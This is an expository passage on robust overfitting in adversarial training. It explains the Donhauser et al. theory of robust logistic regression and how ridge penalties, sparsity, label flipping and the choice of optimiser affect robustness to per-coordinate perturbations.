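Donhauser and colleagues tested whether early stopping also helps a small neural network on images with almost no label noise, using the digits 1 and 3 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To remove ambiguous or mislabelled images, they first trained networks of three widths on the full training data and discarded every image that at least one network needed more than 100 epochs (passes through the data) to fit. They then trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 of the remaining images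 and attacked the test images by searching in ten steps for the worst change to each pixel.

The networks' robust accuracy was clearly higher at its best point during training than at the end. Other researchers had proposed this kind of cleaning as a cure for robust overfitting, so the result is some evidence that label noise is not the whole explanation. The evidence is not strong, because the comparison uses the best test accuracy over the whole run, which can only favour early stopping, and because an image that networks fit quickly may still have a wrong label. The experiment also differs from the linear model in almost every respect, so it cannot show that orthogonal error is the cause.

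A larger effect in adversarially trained deep networks prompted this research. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against attacks that change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 71.9% to 78.6%, and on ImageNet, under a weaker attack, from 62.7% to 85.5%.

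Stopping at the best point made plain adversarial training as good as newer methods. TRADES, a leading algorithm at the time, had a reported error of 43.4%, but when Rice and colleagues reproduced it and trained to convergence, its error also rose, to 50.6%. Explicit penalties on the weights did no better than early stopping, and only extra unlabelled data sometimes did better.

An increase of eight percentage points is far larger than any gain from early stopping in the linear model at $\gamma = 2$, so the regression theory shows at most that such an effect can occur without noise. Adversarially trained logistic regression is the closer linear analogue. It can fit every perturbed example, and Donhauser and colleagues find that early stopping helps there too.

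Researchers still haven't agreed on what causes robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10 it is mild when the attack can change a pixel by 2 brightness levels and becomes more severe for larger attacks. The linear model shows the same dependence on attack size, but most explanations would predict this, including the paper's own, which is based on features shared by several image classes. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls robust overfitting a central failure mode of adversarial training. It cites studies that attribute it to sharp loss landscapes and to memorising certain training examples, and it describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. *Does Order Matter* (2026) adds explanations based on the stability of the training algorithm and on how complex a function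 the network must represent to be robust.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer vision transformer, a small version of a common image model, can reach zero adversarial training loss and still have a small robust test error, provided that the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the attack is not too large. Exact fitting therefore does not always ruin robustness. This is consistent with the linear results, because a small error at the end of training may still be larger than the error at some earlier time. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová make the same distinction for unattacked models, where an interpolator can predict well without being the best point on its own training path.

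## Robust max-margin classifiers on noiseless labels

In regression, the minimum-norm interpolator has the best available direction but is too long, so shortening it helps. A classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its weights, so shortening them changes nothing, with or without an attack. A ridge penalty can therefore make a classifier more robust only by changing that direction.

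A classifier needs only the correct sign to fit an adversarially perturbed example, whereas a regression model needs the exact value. With enough dimensions, a classifier can therefore fit every perturbed training example at once. Donhauser gives this as the reason for training the classifiers, but not the regression models, on perturbed inputs.

### Robust logistic regression and its limit

The margin of an example is $y\langle\theta,x\rangle$, where the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$. It is positive when the classifier is right. Logistic regression charges each example $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, which falls towards zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. Robust logistic regression applies this charge to the worst perturbed version of each example, and Donhauser and colleagues add a ridge penalty:

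$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \arg\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\delta\in U(\epsilon)} \log\big(1+e^{-y_i\langle\theta,\,x_i+\delta\rangle}\big) + \lambda\|\theta\|_2^2 .$$

The set $U(\epsilon)$ contains perturbations that change each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$. In 8,000 dimensions, an attacker with $\epsilon = 0.1$ can move an input a distance of 8.9, a tenth of the input's typical length. The attacks in the regression experiments had length 0.4.

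As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the weights grow without limit but their direction converges. To see where, write the weights as a length $L$ times a unit vector, and let $m$ be the smallest margin that this unit vector has on any perturbed training example. This is its robust margin. The average loss is at most $\log(1+e^{-Lm})$ and at least $1/n$ of that. When $L$ is large, both bounds are close to multiples of $e^{-Lm}$, so a direction with a larger robust margin eventually beats any other, whatever its margins on the remaining examples. The limit is the robust max-margin classifier:

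$$\hat\theta_0 = \arg\min_\theta \|\theta\|_2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \min_{\delta\in U(\epsilon)} y_i\langle\theta, x_i+\delta\rangle \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i .$$

Finding the shortest weight vector with margin 1 gives the same direction as finding the unit-length vector with the largest margin. Gradient descent on the unpenalized loss also converges to this direction.

A classifier with a small positive penalty may also have a positive robust margin and so classify every perturbed training example correctly. The comparison between $\lambda\to0$ and $\lambda>0$ is therefore between the largest possible margin and a smaller one, which may be positive or negative.

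In the earlier two-dimensional example, the truth is $(1,0)$ and the single training input $(1,1)$ is now labelled $+1$. The attacker may change only the second coordinate, by up to 0.4. For positive weights, the worst margin is $\theta_1 + 0.6\,\theta_2$, so the max-margin classifier and every ridge solution point along $(1, 0.6)$. The ridge penalty changes only the length of $\theta$, which doesn't affect the predictions. With many examples, the penalty also affects the direction, because it changes their relative weights in the loss.

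### The worst change to an example

Donhauser and colleagues assume that the true parameter has a single nonzero entry, $\theta^\star = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$. The label is then the sign of the input's first coordinate, and a perturbation is consistent if it does not change that coordinate.

With this choice the attacker's problem splits into separate problems for each coordinate. To lower the margin as far as possible, the attacker moves coordinate $j$ by $\epsilon$ in the direction that opposes $y\,\theta_j$, which costs the classifier $\epsilon|\theta_j|$. Adding up over all coordinates except the first gives

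$$\min_{\delta}\; y\langle\theta, x+\delta\rangle = y\langle\theta,x\rangle - \epsilon\sum_{j\ge2}|\theta_j| .$$

The sum is the $\ell_1$ norm of the orthogonal part of the weights, $\|\theta_\perp\|_1$. The logistic loss decreases with the margin, so the worst-case loss is the loss at this reduced margin. If the attacker may also change the first coordinate, the margin falls by a further $\epsilon|\theta_1|$.

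For other true parameters, *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) shows that the deduction is $\epsilon$ times the smallest $\ell_1$ norm of $\theta - \mu\theta^\star$ over all numbers $\mu$. This is never more than $\epsilon\|\theta_\perp\|_1$ and is often less. For example, if the true parameter points along $(1,1,1)$ and the model is $(1,0,0)$, the orthogonal part is $(2/3,-1/3,-1/3)$, with an $\ell_1$ norm of $4/3$, but the attacker can lower the margin by only $\epsilon$. An attacker who raises the first coordinate must lower the others to keep the perturbation consistent, and reaches the cap on a coordinate before exploiting all three weights in full. For Euclidean attacks, the length of the orthogonal part is exact for every true parameter.

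In classification, consistency is also a stricter condition than preserving the label. An attacker who moves an input towards the true boundary without crossing it changes $\langle\theta^\star,x\rangle$ but not its sign. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore point out that the consistent risk is a lower bound on the damage from label-preserving attacks, and the usual risk under unrestricted attacks is an upper bound. They also prove that, without label noise, a consistent attack of size $\epsilon$ causes exactly as much error as an unrestricted attack of smaller size $\rho\epsilon$. With one nonzero entry in the true parameter, $\rho$ is the share of the classifier's $\ell_1$ norm that lies outside the first coordinate.

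### The robust 0-1 risk

The robust risk is now the probability that some allowed perturbation of a fresh input makes the prediction wrong. It depends on the weights through two numbers. The first is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the true parameter, and the second is the attacker's reach, the most by which the attacker can move the output once the weights have length 1:

$$u = \frac{\langle\theta^\star,\theta\rangle}{\|\theta\|_2}, \qquad t = \frac{\epsilon\|\theta_\perp\|_1}{\|\theta\|_2} .$$

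Without an attack, the classifier errs when the input falls between its boundary and the true one. These two hyperplanes meet at an angle of $\arccos(u)$, and Gaussian inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so the standard risk is $\arccos(u)/\pi$.

An attacker adds the inputs that the classifier gets right by less than $t$. After scaling, the output $Z$ on a random input is a standard normal variable, and the true score is $uZ + \sqrt{1-u^2}\,Z'$, where $Z'$ is an independent standard normal variable. A prediction with output $x > 0$ is therefore right with probability $\Phi\big(ux/\sqrt{1-u^2}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Negative outputs behave in the same way by symmetry. Weighting by the normal density $\varphi$ gives

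$$R_\epsilon(\theta) = \frac{\arccos u}{\pi} + 2\int_0^t \varphi(x)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{ux}{\sqrt{1-u^2}}\right)dx .$$

Donhauser and colleagues write the same quantity with the error function, using $\Phi(z) = \tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)\big)$:

$$R_\epsilon(\theta) = \frac{\arccos u}{\pi} + \frac12\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt2}\right) + I(t,u), \qquad I(t,u) = \int_0^t \varphi(x)\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{ux}{\sqrt{2(1-u^2)}}\right)dx .$$

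The formula above matches the paper's main theorem and is correct. The lemma in the appendix misprints erf as $\Phi$ inside the integral $I$. For a classifier orthogonal to the ground truth and an attacker allowed perturbations of unlimited size, the lemma as printed would give a risk of 1.25, whereas the correct formula gives 1.

The reach can affect the risk under attack far more than the angle does. For example, classifiers in 8,000 dimensions with $u = 0.9$ all have a standard risk of 14%. If the orthogonal part lies in a single irrelevant coordinate, an attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$ raises the risk to 16%. The same attack raises it to 37% if the orthogonal part is spread evenly over 100 coordinates, and can make practically every prediction wrong if it is spread over all 7,999.

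### Attacks that shrink as the dimension grows

An orthogonal part of fixed Euclidean length can have an $\ell_1$ norm as large as $\sqrt d$ times that length. For a classifier whose orthogonal part attains this bound, the largest change an attack with fixed $\epsilon$ can make to the output would grow without bound as $d$ grows, and the robust risk would tend to 1.

Donhauser and colleagues therefore shrink the attack by setting $\epsilon = \epsilon_0/\sqrt d$ with $\epsilon_0$ fixed. When a reviewer questioned this choice, Donhauser answered that the resulting predictions match finite-size simulations, and that otherwise a positive robust margin would not be possible in the limit. Vilucchio and colleagues use the same scaling (in their units, the inputs are smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$) and cite several earlier analyses that also use it.

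Comparing the limit with an experiment requires converting the actual attack size $\epsilon$ into $\epsilon_0$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 1,000 examples, $\epsilon_0 = 0.05\sqrt{1000\,\gamma}$, which is 2.7 at $\gamma = 3$ and 4.5 at $\gamma = 8$. A theoretical curve for a fixed $\epsilon$ therefore uses a different $\epsilon_0$ at each ratio $\gamma$.

### The theorem

The theorem assumes standard normal inputs, noiseless labels, the true parameter $(1,0,\dots,0)$ and attacks of size $\epsilon_0/\sqrt d$. It covers both the ridge solutions with $\lambda>0$ and the robust max-margin classifier. As $n$ and $d$ grow with $d/n\to\gamma$, three features of the trained weights converge in probability to fixed numbers:

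$$\langle\hat\theta,\theta^\star\rangle \to \nu_\parallel, \qquad \|\hat\theta_\perp\|_2 \to \nu_\perp, \qquad \frac{\|\hat\theta_\perp\|_1}{\sqrt d} \to b .$$

With $\nu = \sqrt{\nu_\parallel^2+\nu_\perp^2}$, the cosine converges to $\nu_\parallel/\nu$ and the reach to $\epsilon_0 b/\nu$. Inserting these into the closed form gives the limiting risks:

$$R(\hat\theta_\lambda) \to \frac1\pi\arccos\frac{\nu_\parallel}{\nu}, \qquad R_\epsilon(\hat\theta_\lambda) \to \frac1\pi\arccos\frac{\nu_\parallel}{\nu} + \frac12\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon_0 b}{\sqrt2\,\nu}\right) + I\!\left(\frac{\epsilon_0 b}{\nu},\frac{\nu_\parallel}{\nu}\right).$$

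Ridge regression has an explicit solution, and random matrix theory gives its limits directly. Logistic regression has none, so the three numbers come from solving a small optimisation problem.

### How the proof reduces the problem to a few scalars

The tool is the Convex Gaussian Minimax Theorem, which applies to problems of the form

$$\min_\theta\max_v\; v^\top G\,\theta + \psi(v,\theta),$$

where $G$ is an $n\times d$ matrix of independent standard normal entries and $\psi$ is convex in $\theta$ and concave in $v$. The theorem allows one to replace the random term by

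$$\|v\|_2\,g^\top\theta + \|\theta\|_2\,h^\top v,$$

where $g$ and $h$ are random vectors with $d$ and $n$ entries. In high dimensions the solutions of the two problems concentrate around the same values. With 1,000 examples in 8,000 dimensions, 9,000 random numbers thus take the place of 8 million.

To bring training into this form, Donhauser and colleagues treat the $n$ margins as separate variables and link them to the weights with Lagrange multipliers, which serve as $v$. The inputs then enter the objective only through a product of the multipliers, the data matrix and the weights. The labels depend on the inputs, which would normally rule out the theorem. But they depend only on the first coordinate, which is independent of the others, so splitting it off leaves a Gaussian matrix that is independent of the labels.

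The theorem also requires bounded variables. A positive penalty bounds the weights, but the max-margin classifier needs a separate argument. Donhauser and colleagues adapted one from Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, who had analysed adversarially trained classifiers on data from two Gaussian distributions, one per class, with a constant attack size. They had to rework the proof because that scaling excludes a true parameter with one nonzero entry.

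After the replacement, the optimisation over directions has an explicit solution, and averages over examples and coordinates converge to expectations. For $\lambda>0$, the remaining problem has six scalar unknowns. It minimises over $\nu_\parallel$, $\nu_\perp$, $b$ and an auxiliary variable $\tau$, and maximises over $r$ and $\mu$, the objective

$$\mathbb{E}\,M\!\Big(\nu_\parallel|Z_1| + \nu_\perp Z_2 - \epsilon_0 b,\ \frac{\tau}{r}\Big) + \frac{r\tau}{2} - \mu b + \lambda\big(\nu_\parallel^2+\nu_\perp^2\big) - \nu_\perp\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big(\sqrt\gamma\,r|Z|-\mu\big)_+^2} .$$

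Here $Z$, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables, the subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero, and $M(x,s) = \min_y \big\{(x-y)^2/(2s) + \log(1+e^{-y})\big\}$ is a smoothed logistic loss.

The first argument of $M$ resembles the margin of a perturbed example. The term $\nu_\parallel|Z_1|$ comes from the true coordinate and always has the sign of $\nu_\parallel$ because the labels are noiseless. The term $\nu_\perp Z_2$ comes from the irrelevant coordinates and would raise or lower the margin at random if the weights were independent of the training inputs. But the weights depend on those inputs, because training adjusts them to raise the margins there. The smoothing and the last term of the objective account for this dependence, whose effect grows with $\gamma$ because more dimensions give the classifier more freedom to raise those margins. The term $\epsilon_0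 b$ is the amount the attack subtracts from the margin, and $\mu$ is the penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm.

The max-margin classifier leads to a similar problem with seven unknowns.

### What the equations predict

In the abstract of the workshop paper, Donhauser and colleagues say they prove that a vanishing training loss is harmful. The theorem gives the values of the limits, but no inequality between the risk at $\lambda\to0$ and the risk at a positive $\lambda$. Unlike in regression, there is no formula for the unknowns that one could differentiate, so Donhauser and colleagues solved the equations numerically and compared the resulting curves. They report that the solver becomes unstable at small $\gamma$, so the comparison covers ratios from about 3 to 8.

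Solving the max-margin equations for 1,000 examples and 8,000 dimensions indicates the sizes involved. The case at the other end of the range, a very large penalty, is even easier to calculate. The weights then shrink towards zero, but their direction converges, and only the direction affects the risk. Donhauser explained this in reply to a reviewer who had expected the shrinking weights to give a high risk.

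| Attack size $\epsilon$ | Classifier | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | robust max-margin | 20% | 64% |
| 0.05 | very large penalty | 19% | 51% |
| 0.1 | robust max-margin | 7% | 30% |
| 0.1 | very large penalty | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Each row uses the same attack size in training and testing, with consistent perturbations. The penalty lowers both risks at both attack sizes, but it produces a good classifier only at $\epsilon = 0.1$, where it cuts the robust risk by more than 90%. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the max-margin classifier has a robust risk above 50%, and the very large penalty only lowers it to about 50%, roughly what a classifier that gives every input the same label would have.

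The larger attack goes with lower risks because the attack in training penalizes the classifier for every irrelevant coordinate it uses. With only one relevant coordinate, a larger penalty helps the classifier recover the ground truth.

Donhauser and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 examples at several ratios, using $\epsilon = 0.05$, consistent perturbations and a penalty of 1, and compared their standard and robust risks with the theoretical curves. The simulated risks follow the curves, and the theory predicts the benefit of the penalty. Because the simulations used a fixed attack size, the agreement supports the scaling of the attack as well as the equations.

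### Varying the penalty and the training time

The main experiment uses 1,000 examples in 8,000 dimensions with $\epsilon = 0.1$. The training perturbations are limited only in size, as in ordinary adversarial training, but the robust risk counts only consistent ones. Donhauser and colleagues computed the standard and robust risks from the closed form, with a numerical integral for the robust risk, so the results have no error from a finite test set or from an attack algorithm that misses the worst perturbation.

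For each penalty, they found the weights with a commercial convex solver, which was faster and more accurate than the free alternatives. At $\lambda = 0$, no single set of weights minimizes the logistic loss, so they solved the max-margin problem directly.

As the penalty falls, the robust margin rises from negative values, passes zero when the classifier first gets every perturbed training example right, and approaches its maximum. Lowering the penalty well beyond that zero point substantially increases both the standard and the robust risk. Someone watching only the training data would see little reason to stop there, because the classifier makes no errors, even on perturbed examples, and the margins are still improving.

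On a workshop poster, Donhauser and colleagues say that ridge regularisation yields a negative robust margin and so avoids the max-margin solution. This is true only for large penalties. As the penalty goes to zero, the robust margin approaches its maximum, which is positive in this setting, so all sufficiently small penalties give a positive margin.

In simulations, stopping gradient descent early also gave markedly lower standard and robust risks than running it for all 500,000 steps. The runs started from zero and minimized the loss without a penalty. Because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls, the step size started at 0.01 and doubled every 30,000 steps for the first 300,000. The theorem does not cover early stopping, since it applies to the ridge solutions and the max-margin classifier but not to the points along the path of gradient descent.

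Regularisation lowers the standard risk here, whereas in regression a penalty always reduced accuracy on clean inputs. The robust max-margin classifier has higher standard and robust risk than the regularised classifier, which is worse only in training fit. Because the standard risk is the angle to the true parameter divided by $\pi$, the drop also shows that the regularised classifier is closer in direction to the true parameter.

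### Ruling out noise from the attack itself

The labels in this experiment are noiseless, but the training procedure can still introduce something like label noise. If perturbations are limited only in size, an attacker may change the first coordinate of an input. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this can flip the coordinate's sign whenever it lies between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, which happens for 8% of standard normal draws. The perturbed input then lies on the wrong side of the true boundary but keeps its old label, so even the true parameter would misclassify it. A sceptic could say that the max-margin classifier overfits these examples, and that regularisation helps because it reduces overfitting to noise.

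The theorem cannot resolve this objection. Its limits are the same for both kinds of training perturbation because the extra deduction for the first coordinate, $\epsilon_0|\theta_1|/\sqrt d$, vanishes as the dimension grows. But the share of inputs that an attack can push across the boundary also vanishes, so this source of noise is absent in the limit.

Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the training with consistent perturbations, again with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 examples, for a range of dimensions. This kind of training would have revealed the true parameter in regression, but it doesn't in classification, because many other directions also separate the perturbed examples. The true parameter always separates them, so a robust max-margin classifier exists for every sample.

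The two kinds of training gave similar robust risks at every ratio tested. With consistent perturbations, where no example crosses the boundary, training with the best penalty still gave a lower robust risk than the max-margin classifier. The effect therefore doesn't require noise from the attack, and at this attack size such noise makes little difference.

In 500 dimensions, with 200 or 1,000 examples and no penalty, Donhauser and colleagues increased $\epsilon$ and averaged the results over five random training sets. When $\epsilon$ was large, unrestricted perturbations gave a lower robust risk than consistent ones, which counts against the sceptic. With 1,000 examples, the training loss no longer vanishes under large unrestricted perturbations, because they push so many examples across the boundary that no classifier can fit them all. The noise then lowers the robust risk as a regulariser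 would, by keeping training away from the max-margin solution.

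## Why regularisation improves the direction of a robust classifier

The limiting equations for robust logistic regression predict that a ridge penalty helps, but they are too complicated to show why. Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that a larger penalty gives a sparser classifier, with most of its weight in a few coordinates, and support this with simulations. Sparse weights have a smaller $\ell_1$ norm than spread-out weights of the same Euclidean length, so per-coordinate attacks do less damage to them. A ridge penalty depends only on Euclidean length, but it favours sparse weights indirectly by changing how much each training example influences the fit.

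### Average margin and minimum margin

In logistic regression, an example with margin $m$ pulls on the weights with strength $1/(1+e^{m})$. Suppose two examples have robust margins of 0.1 and 2 when the weights have length 1. If we shrink the weights to length 0.01, the strengths are 0.500 and 0.495, which are almost equal. If we stretch the weights to length 10, the strengths are 0.27 and about two billionths, so only the harder example matters.

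A large ridge penalty keeps the weights short. The loss is then nearly linear in the margin, $\log(1+e^{-m}) \approx \log 2 - m/2$, and minimising it for a given length of $\theta$ means maximising the average robust margin

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle - \epsilon\|\theta_\perp\|_1 .$$

As the penalty goes to zero, the direction instead approaches that of the robust max-margin classifier, which maximises the smallest robust margin.

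Different weights can be best for these two goals. Suppose inputs have five coordinates, and only the first determines the label. Two training inputs are labelled $+1$, an easy one, $(2,0,0,0,0)$, and a hard one, $(0.1,0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$. The attacker may change each of the last four coordinates by 0.2. Both weight vectors in the table have length 1.

| Robust margin | Sparse: $(1,0,0,0,0)$ | Spread: $(0.6,0.4,0.4,0.4,0.4)$ |
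|---|---|---|
| Easy input | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| Hard input | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Average | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.54 |

The sparse vector, which is the true parameter, has the larger average, but the spread vector has the larger minimum. The spread vector does well on the hard input because the four irrelevant coordinates happen to be positive there, but they could just as well be negative on a fresh input. For example, the correct label for $(0.1,-0.5,-0.5,-0.5,-0.5)$ is also $+1$, but the spread vector outputs $-0.74$ even without an attack.

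### Raising the smallest margin in high dimensions

With 1,000 examples in 8,000 dimensions, margins are easy to raise in this way because the inputs are nearly orthogonal. The inner product of an input with itself is about 8,000, while its inner product with another input is typically about 89 in magnitude. Adding a small multiple of one input, times its label, to the weights therefore raises that example's unperturbed margin and barely affects the others. However, the input is nonzero in every coordinate, so this also increases the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights, which lowers the robust margin of every example.

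A rough calculation at $\epsilon = 0.1$ shows why this is still worthwhile for a classifier that maximises the smallest margin. The true parameter has an average margin of about 0.80, but its smallest margin over 1,000 examples is typically about 0.001, because some inputs fall very close to the boundary. We can take the 20 examples with the smallest margins, multiply each input by its label and add up the results, leaving out the first coordinate. We then scale the sum to length 0.001 and add it to the true parameter. This raises the margins of those 20 examples by about 0.020 and increases the attack's deduction by about 0.007 for all 1,000. The smallest robust margin rises to about 0.013, more than ten times its earlier value, while the average robust margin falls by only about 1%.

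The added weights don't help on fresh inputs, because they fit accidental features of 20 training examples. An attacker can also exploit them, which raises the robust risk from zero to about 0.6%. The robust max-margin classifier puts much more weight on irrelevant coordinates. Its standard and robust risks at this attack size imply that, when the classifier is scaled to length 1, its orthogonal part has an $\ell_1$ norm of about 3.8. A vector with the same Euclidean length as the orthogonal part would have this $\ell_1$ norm if its weight were spread evenly over about 300 irrelevant coordinates.

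### How a large penalty removes irrelevant coordinates

At the other extreme, when the penalty is very large, the direction has a simple formula. Let $a_j$ be the average of $y_i x_{ij}$ over the training examples, where $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th coordinate of input $i$. Maximising the average robust margin under consistent perturbations gives weights proportional to

$$a_1 \ \text{ for the first coordinate}, \qquad \operatorname{sign}(a_j)\,\max(|a_j|-\epsilon,\,0) \ \text{ for } j\ge2 .$$

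The first coordinate determines the label, so the average $a_1$ is close to 0.80. The other averages have mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.032 for 1,000 examples. An attack size of 0.1 is more than three standard deviations, so only about a dozen of the 7,999 irrelevant coordinates get any weight. The orthogonal part of a classifier of length 1 then has an $\ell_1$ norm of about 0.13, compared with 3.8 for the max-margin classifier. This is why the very large penalty gave such a low robust risk at this attack size.

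At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the penalty helps much less because the threshold is only 1.6 standard deviations and about 900 irrelevant coordinates exceed it.

The threshold comes from the attack used in training. The ridge penalty only keeps the norm of the weights small enough for the threshold to act on averages over all the examples, where the true coordinate can be distinguished from the noise. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related effect in linear classifiers, where training against per-coordinate attacks acts like a penalty of the form $\|w\|_1+\alpha\|w\|_2$, which promotes sparsity.

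### Evidence from the simulations

For penalties between these extremes, the evidence for the conjecture comes from simulations. Donhauser and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 examples in 8,000 dimensions, with consistent perturbations of size 0.1 and a range of penalties, and rescaled every solution to length 1. As the penalty fell, the $\ell_1$ norm and the robust risk both rose, while the smallest robust margin increased and the average robust margin decreased. The true parameter had a large average margin and a small smallest margin, so the strongly regularised classifiers were closer to it on both measures.

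The close match between $\ell_1$ norm and robust risk is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula for the robust risk contains the $\ell_1$ norm of the orthogonal part. Among classifiers at the same angle to the true parameter, one with a larger norm necessarily has a higher risk. Changes in the margins are more informative, since the risk formula does not require the average margin to fall when the penalty falls.

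### Flipping some of the training labels

An unregularised classifier can become more robust when enough of its training labels are wrong, the opposite of what we would expect if fitting noise caused the harm. Donhauser and colleagues flipped increasing fractions of the training labels in the same setting, 1,000 examples in 8,000 dimensions, and averaged the results over five random training sets. With few flips, the classifier could still fit every perturbed example, including those with wrong labels, and training converged to the robust max-margin classifier. Once there were too many flips for any linear classifier to fit all the examples, the training loss stayed above zero and the robust risk fell below that of the max-margin classifier trained on correct labels.

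Margins explain this odd result. When an exact fit is impossible, the logistic loss is minimised at finite weights. Many examples then influence the direction, whereas the max-margin classifier depends only on the hardest ones. The wrong labels do some damage, but they also stop the weights from growing without limit. Large unrestricted perturbations also made an exact fit impossible in the 500-dimensional experiments, and they had a similar effect.

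The share of flipped labels needed to rule out a robust max-margin classifier depends on the overparameterisation ratio. For a given share, the limiting theory has a threshold ratio above which such a classifier still exists, because extra dimensions make even wrong labels easier to fit.

Flipping labels is still a bad way to regularise. The classifier with a tuned ridge penalty had a lower robust risk than the unregularised one at every noise level, and Donhauser and colleagues advise against adding label noise to make classifiers more robust. The experiment is useful mainly because it separates wrong labels from the harm caused by an exact fit, which usually occur together.

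### Euclidean attacks and ordinary training

If the penalty helps because of sparsity, the benefit should disappear when the attack does not depend on the $\ell_1$ norm. An unrestricted Euclidean attack of size $\epsilon$ lowers every margin by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_2$. For weights of length 1, this reduction is the same for every direction, so training against the attack has the same max-margin direction as ordinary training. Donhauser and colleagues tested this with attacks of size 0.5, unrestricted in training and consistent at test time. Both risks were large, and even the best ridge penalty hardly lowered them.

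They had expected this, reasoning that training against Euclidean attacks should give roughly a rescaled copy of the ordinary classifier, which makes the same predictions. That argument is incomplete, because a ridge penalty can also change the direction of an ordinary classifier. Their simulations supply the missing evidence, since they found no overfitting in either risk when they trained without attacks.

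With 1,000 examples in 8,000 dimensions, a very large penalty now keeps all 7,999 noisy averages, because there is no threshold without a per-coordinate attack. The limiting calculation gives a standard risk of 41% for this classifier and also for the ordinary max-margin classifier, which is the other extreme of the penalty. A consistent Euclidean attack of size 0.5 raises both risks to about 61%. The two classifiers are nearly the same because spreading the weight over many coordinates no longer reduces the margin under attack. The sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its label, gives almost every example a good margin, so it nearly maximises the minimum margin as well as the average margin.

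A per-coordinate attack of size 0.1 can make almost every prediction of these classifiers wrong, whatever the regularisation penalty. We therefore can't use the robust risk after ordinary training to measure the effect of regularisation.

The results for Euclidean attacks also limit the claim that interpolation harms robustness. In regression, interpolation reduces robustness to these attacks, but in classification, avoiding the max-margin solution brings almost no benefit unless it changes how the weight is distributed over the coordinates.

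### Different optimisers reach different exact fits

Gradient descent converges to the robust max-margin classifier considered so far, but other optimisers have other limits. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) studies steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given step length. This is gradient descent if step length is measured in the Euclidean norm, and coordinate descent if it is measured in the $\ell_1$ norm. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step.

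For infinitely small steps and data that a linear classifier can separate under attack, steepest descent in an $\ell_r$ norm provably converges to the classifier with the largest robust margin relative to that norm. Gradient descent ($r = 2$) and coordinate descent ($r = 1$) therefore both fit every perturbed example, but generally with different weights. Against per-coordinate attacks, the gradient descent limit also minimises a weighted sum of the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ norms among classifiers with ordinary margins of at least 1, and the coefficient on the $\ell_1$ norm grows with the attack size. The coordinate descent limit minimises the $\ell_1$ norm alone.

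Changing the parameterisation can have the same effect as changing the optimiser. In a diagonal linear network, each weight is a difference of squares, $w_j = u_j^2 - v_j^2$, and gradient descent adjusts $u$ and $v$. The network can still represent every linear classifier, but the smallest value of $u_j^2 + v_j^2$ that produces a given $w_j$ is $|w_j|$, so a small Euclidean norm in $u$ and $v$ corresponds to a small $\ell_1$ norm in $w$. Tsilivis and colleagues prove only that gradient descent converges to a point satisfying the first-order conditions for minimum norm, although they expect that point to be the minimum.

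Their simulations with per-coordinate attacks measured how far robust accuracy fell from the training set to the test set. When both the true parameter and the inputs were dense, gradient descent, coordinate descent and the diagonal network generalised about equally well in ordinary training. But in adversarial training on few examples, the drop was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent than for the others. When the true parameter had only about 4 nonzero entries and the inputs about 512, coordinate descent and the diagonal network generalised better than gradient descent even without an attack, and their advantage grew with one.

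A small $\ell_1$ norm is not always better. Coordinate descent did not outperform gradient descent when the true parameter was dense and the inputs were very sparse. The choice of norm also stops mattering at the strongest attack that still permits separation. The largest possible robust margin is then zero in every norm, so any classifier that separates the perturbed data is a max-margin classifier.

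The limit theorems describe training that runs forever, and convergence can be very slow. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove that gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the robust max-margin direction at a rate of $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. They also give a two-example dataset on which convergence is no faster. After 500,000 steps, $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ is still about 0.2. A practical run may therefore end well short of the max-margin direction even if no one intended to stop early.

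The choice of optimiser also affects the robustness of neural networks, but it is harder to predict which one will do better. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish handwritten 2s from 7s under attacks of size 0.2. Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, had a robust test accuracy about 4 percentage points higher than gradient descent, averaged over three runs. Both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training data, but only gradient descent showed robust overfitting. With convolutional networks, gradient descent did better.

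### Exact fitting or the norm

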